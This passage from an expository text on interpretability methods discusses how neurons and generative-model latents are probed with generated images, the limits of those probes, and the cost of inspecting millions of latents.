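The generator also limits the results, because a search can only return images that the generator can produce. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* used a generator that had learned to turn the internal activity of an image classifier called CaffeNet back into pictures. It can produce a huge range of contours, colours and textures, including some that resemble no object.

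Suppose a neuron prefers bars tilted 30 degrees from horizontal, and its response to any bar is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between that bar and the preferred one. If the generator can draw only horizontal and vertical bars, the horizontal one gets 75% of the maximum response and the vertical one 25%. The search returns a horizontal bar, and the investigator wrongly concludes that the neuron prefers horizontal bars. Testing the neuron with photographs as well would help, since any photograph that evokes a stronger response than the search's image shows that the search missed a better stimulus. Repeating the search with a differently trained generator would show which features of the image depend on the generator.

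As with other optimised images, parts of the evolved picture may not affect the neuron. An investigator can check by altering one region at a time and showing the picture again.

Even a perfect search can give too narrow an answer. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no shared meaning. For example, one neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. These images may share a smaller feature that people find hard to notice when they look at whole objects.

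The other approach matches neurons with the latents of a model that has its own decoder. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, trained a beta-VAE on faces and compared its latents with neurons in a face-responsive region of the macaque brain. They found a strong correspondence between single neurons and single latents for factors such as age or gender. Traversing a neuron's matching latent then suggests what the neuron responds to.

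A match between a neuron and a single latent is informative because it depends on the model's choice of axes, which free samples can't reveal. In the disc models, a neuron that tracked size would correlate perfectly with latent a, but only at 0.71 with u and at −0.71 with v. However, a VAE's axes partly reflect the directions in which its training images vary most, so the match might arise because the brain and the model have both adapted to similar statistics.

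The decoder limits this method too. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* applied a similar model to the human brain's responses to faces. The model's latents did not seem to represent fine details such as the relative position and size of the eyes or nose, although earlier work had found that face regions in primates encode such details. A neuron that tracked the distance between the eyes would have no proper match in such a model. An investigator might pair it with the nearest latent, such as one for face width, and the traversal would then show the wrong feature.

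### Latents with no typical picture

Faces and digits suit this method because each has a typical appearance, but a relation doesn't have one. Suppose a model draws two shapes side by side, each from ten possible types, and one latent decides whether they match. When the latent is on, both shapes have the same randomly chosen type, and when it is off, they have two different randomly chosen types. Either way, each type appears equally often on each side, so the average image is the same. The difference between the averages is blank, and the latent's covariance with every pixel is zero, even though it controls whether the shapes match.

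Looking at separate samples works better, but everything else in them varies. Suppose each picture contains two shapes, and each shape has ten properties that take one of two values at random, such as large or small and striped or plain. The 20 properties form 190 pairs. In eight pictures, one or two irrelevant pairs on average will agree every time or disagree every time by chance. With 16 pictures, the expected number falls to about 0.006, but the viewer still has to think of comparing the right pair.

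A more efficient test is to generate a picture twice from the same random numbers, once with the latent on and once with it off. If the shapes' types come from those numbers, one shape might change to match the other while everything else stays the same. In a predictive-coding network, this means reusing the noise at every layer.

Many relations may not have a latent of their own. If one latent sets the type of the left shape and another sets the type of the right, clamping either one alone leaves the chance of a match at 10%. The relation appears only when someone sets both latents.

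Plans and values are even harder to recognise in generated samples. The first frames of someone walking into a kitchen look the same whether the person means to cook or to wash up. A model would have to generate long sequences to show the plan, and each would also contain many unrelated events. A latent for value represents how good a situation is, so clamping it high might generate a won game, a warm room or a full plate, which share no shape or colour. Value can also depend on things outside the picture, since a glass of water is worth more to someone who is thirsty. For latents like these, a change in what the system chooses is better evidence of what they encode than a change in the image.

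### The cost of looking

Looking at one row of samples for ten seconds per latent takes about 2,800 hours for a million latents, or nearly 70 working weeks of 40 hours. A million latents also form about 500 billion pairs, and one person spending ten seconds on each would need about 158,000 years without a break. These estimates leave out the time needed to look at free samples for comparison, try several starting points or test the resulting label.

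Researchers already automate some of this work with classifiers. Oliviers and colleagues used one to sort the pictures from every neuron, Ororbia and Kifer used one to label their samples, and Reichert and colleagues used one to score their decoded digits. A classifier is fast, but it can assign only the classes it was trained on. One trained on the ten digits will assign a digit even to a picture of a single stroke. Reichert and colleagues noted that people could disagree with their classifier, particularly about poor images.

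A language model can write a separate label for each latent, as in the LatentExplainer system described earlier, but the pass mark has to rise with the number of labels because more meaningless ones will pass by chance. If an investigator tested a million meaningless labels on 30 pairs of pictures each and required 28 correct answers, fewer than one would pass on average. That takes 30 million judgements, so a machine would have to make them too, and the investigator would need to compare a sample of its answers with people's.

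The investigator needs a shortlist of latent pairs to test. Testing each latent only with the ten others most often active at the same time leaves at most ten million pairs. Checking these would still take one person about 28,000 hours, but a machine could do it. The shortlist omits pairs of latents that rarely occur together in ordinary inputs, so the investigator should add any unusual combinations that matter for the question.
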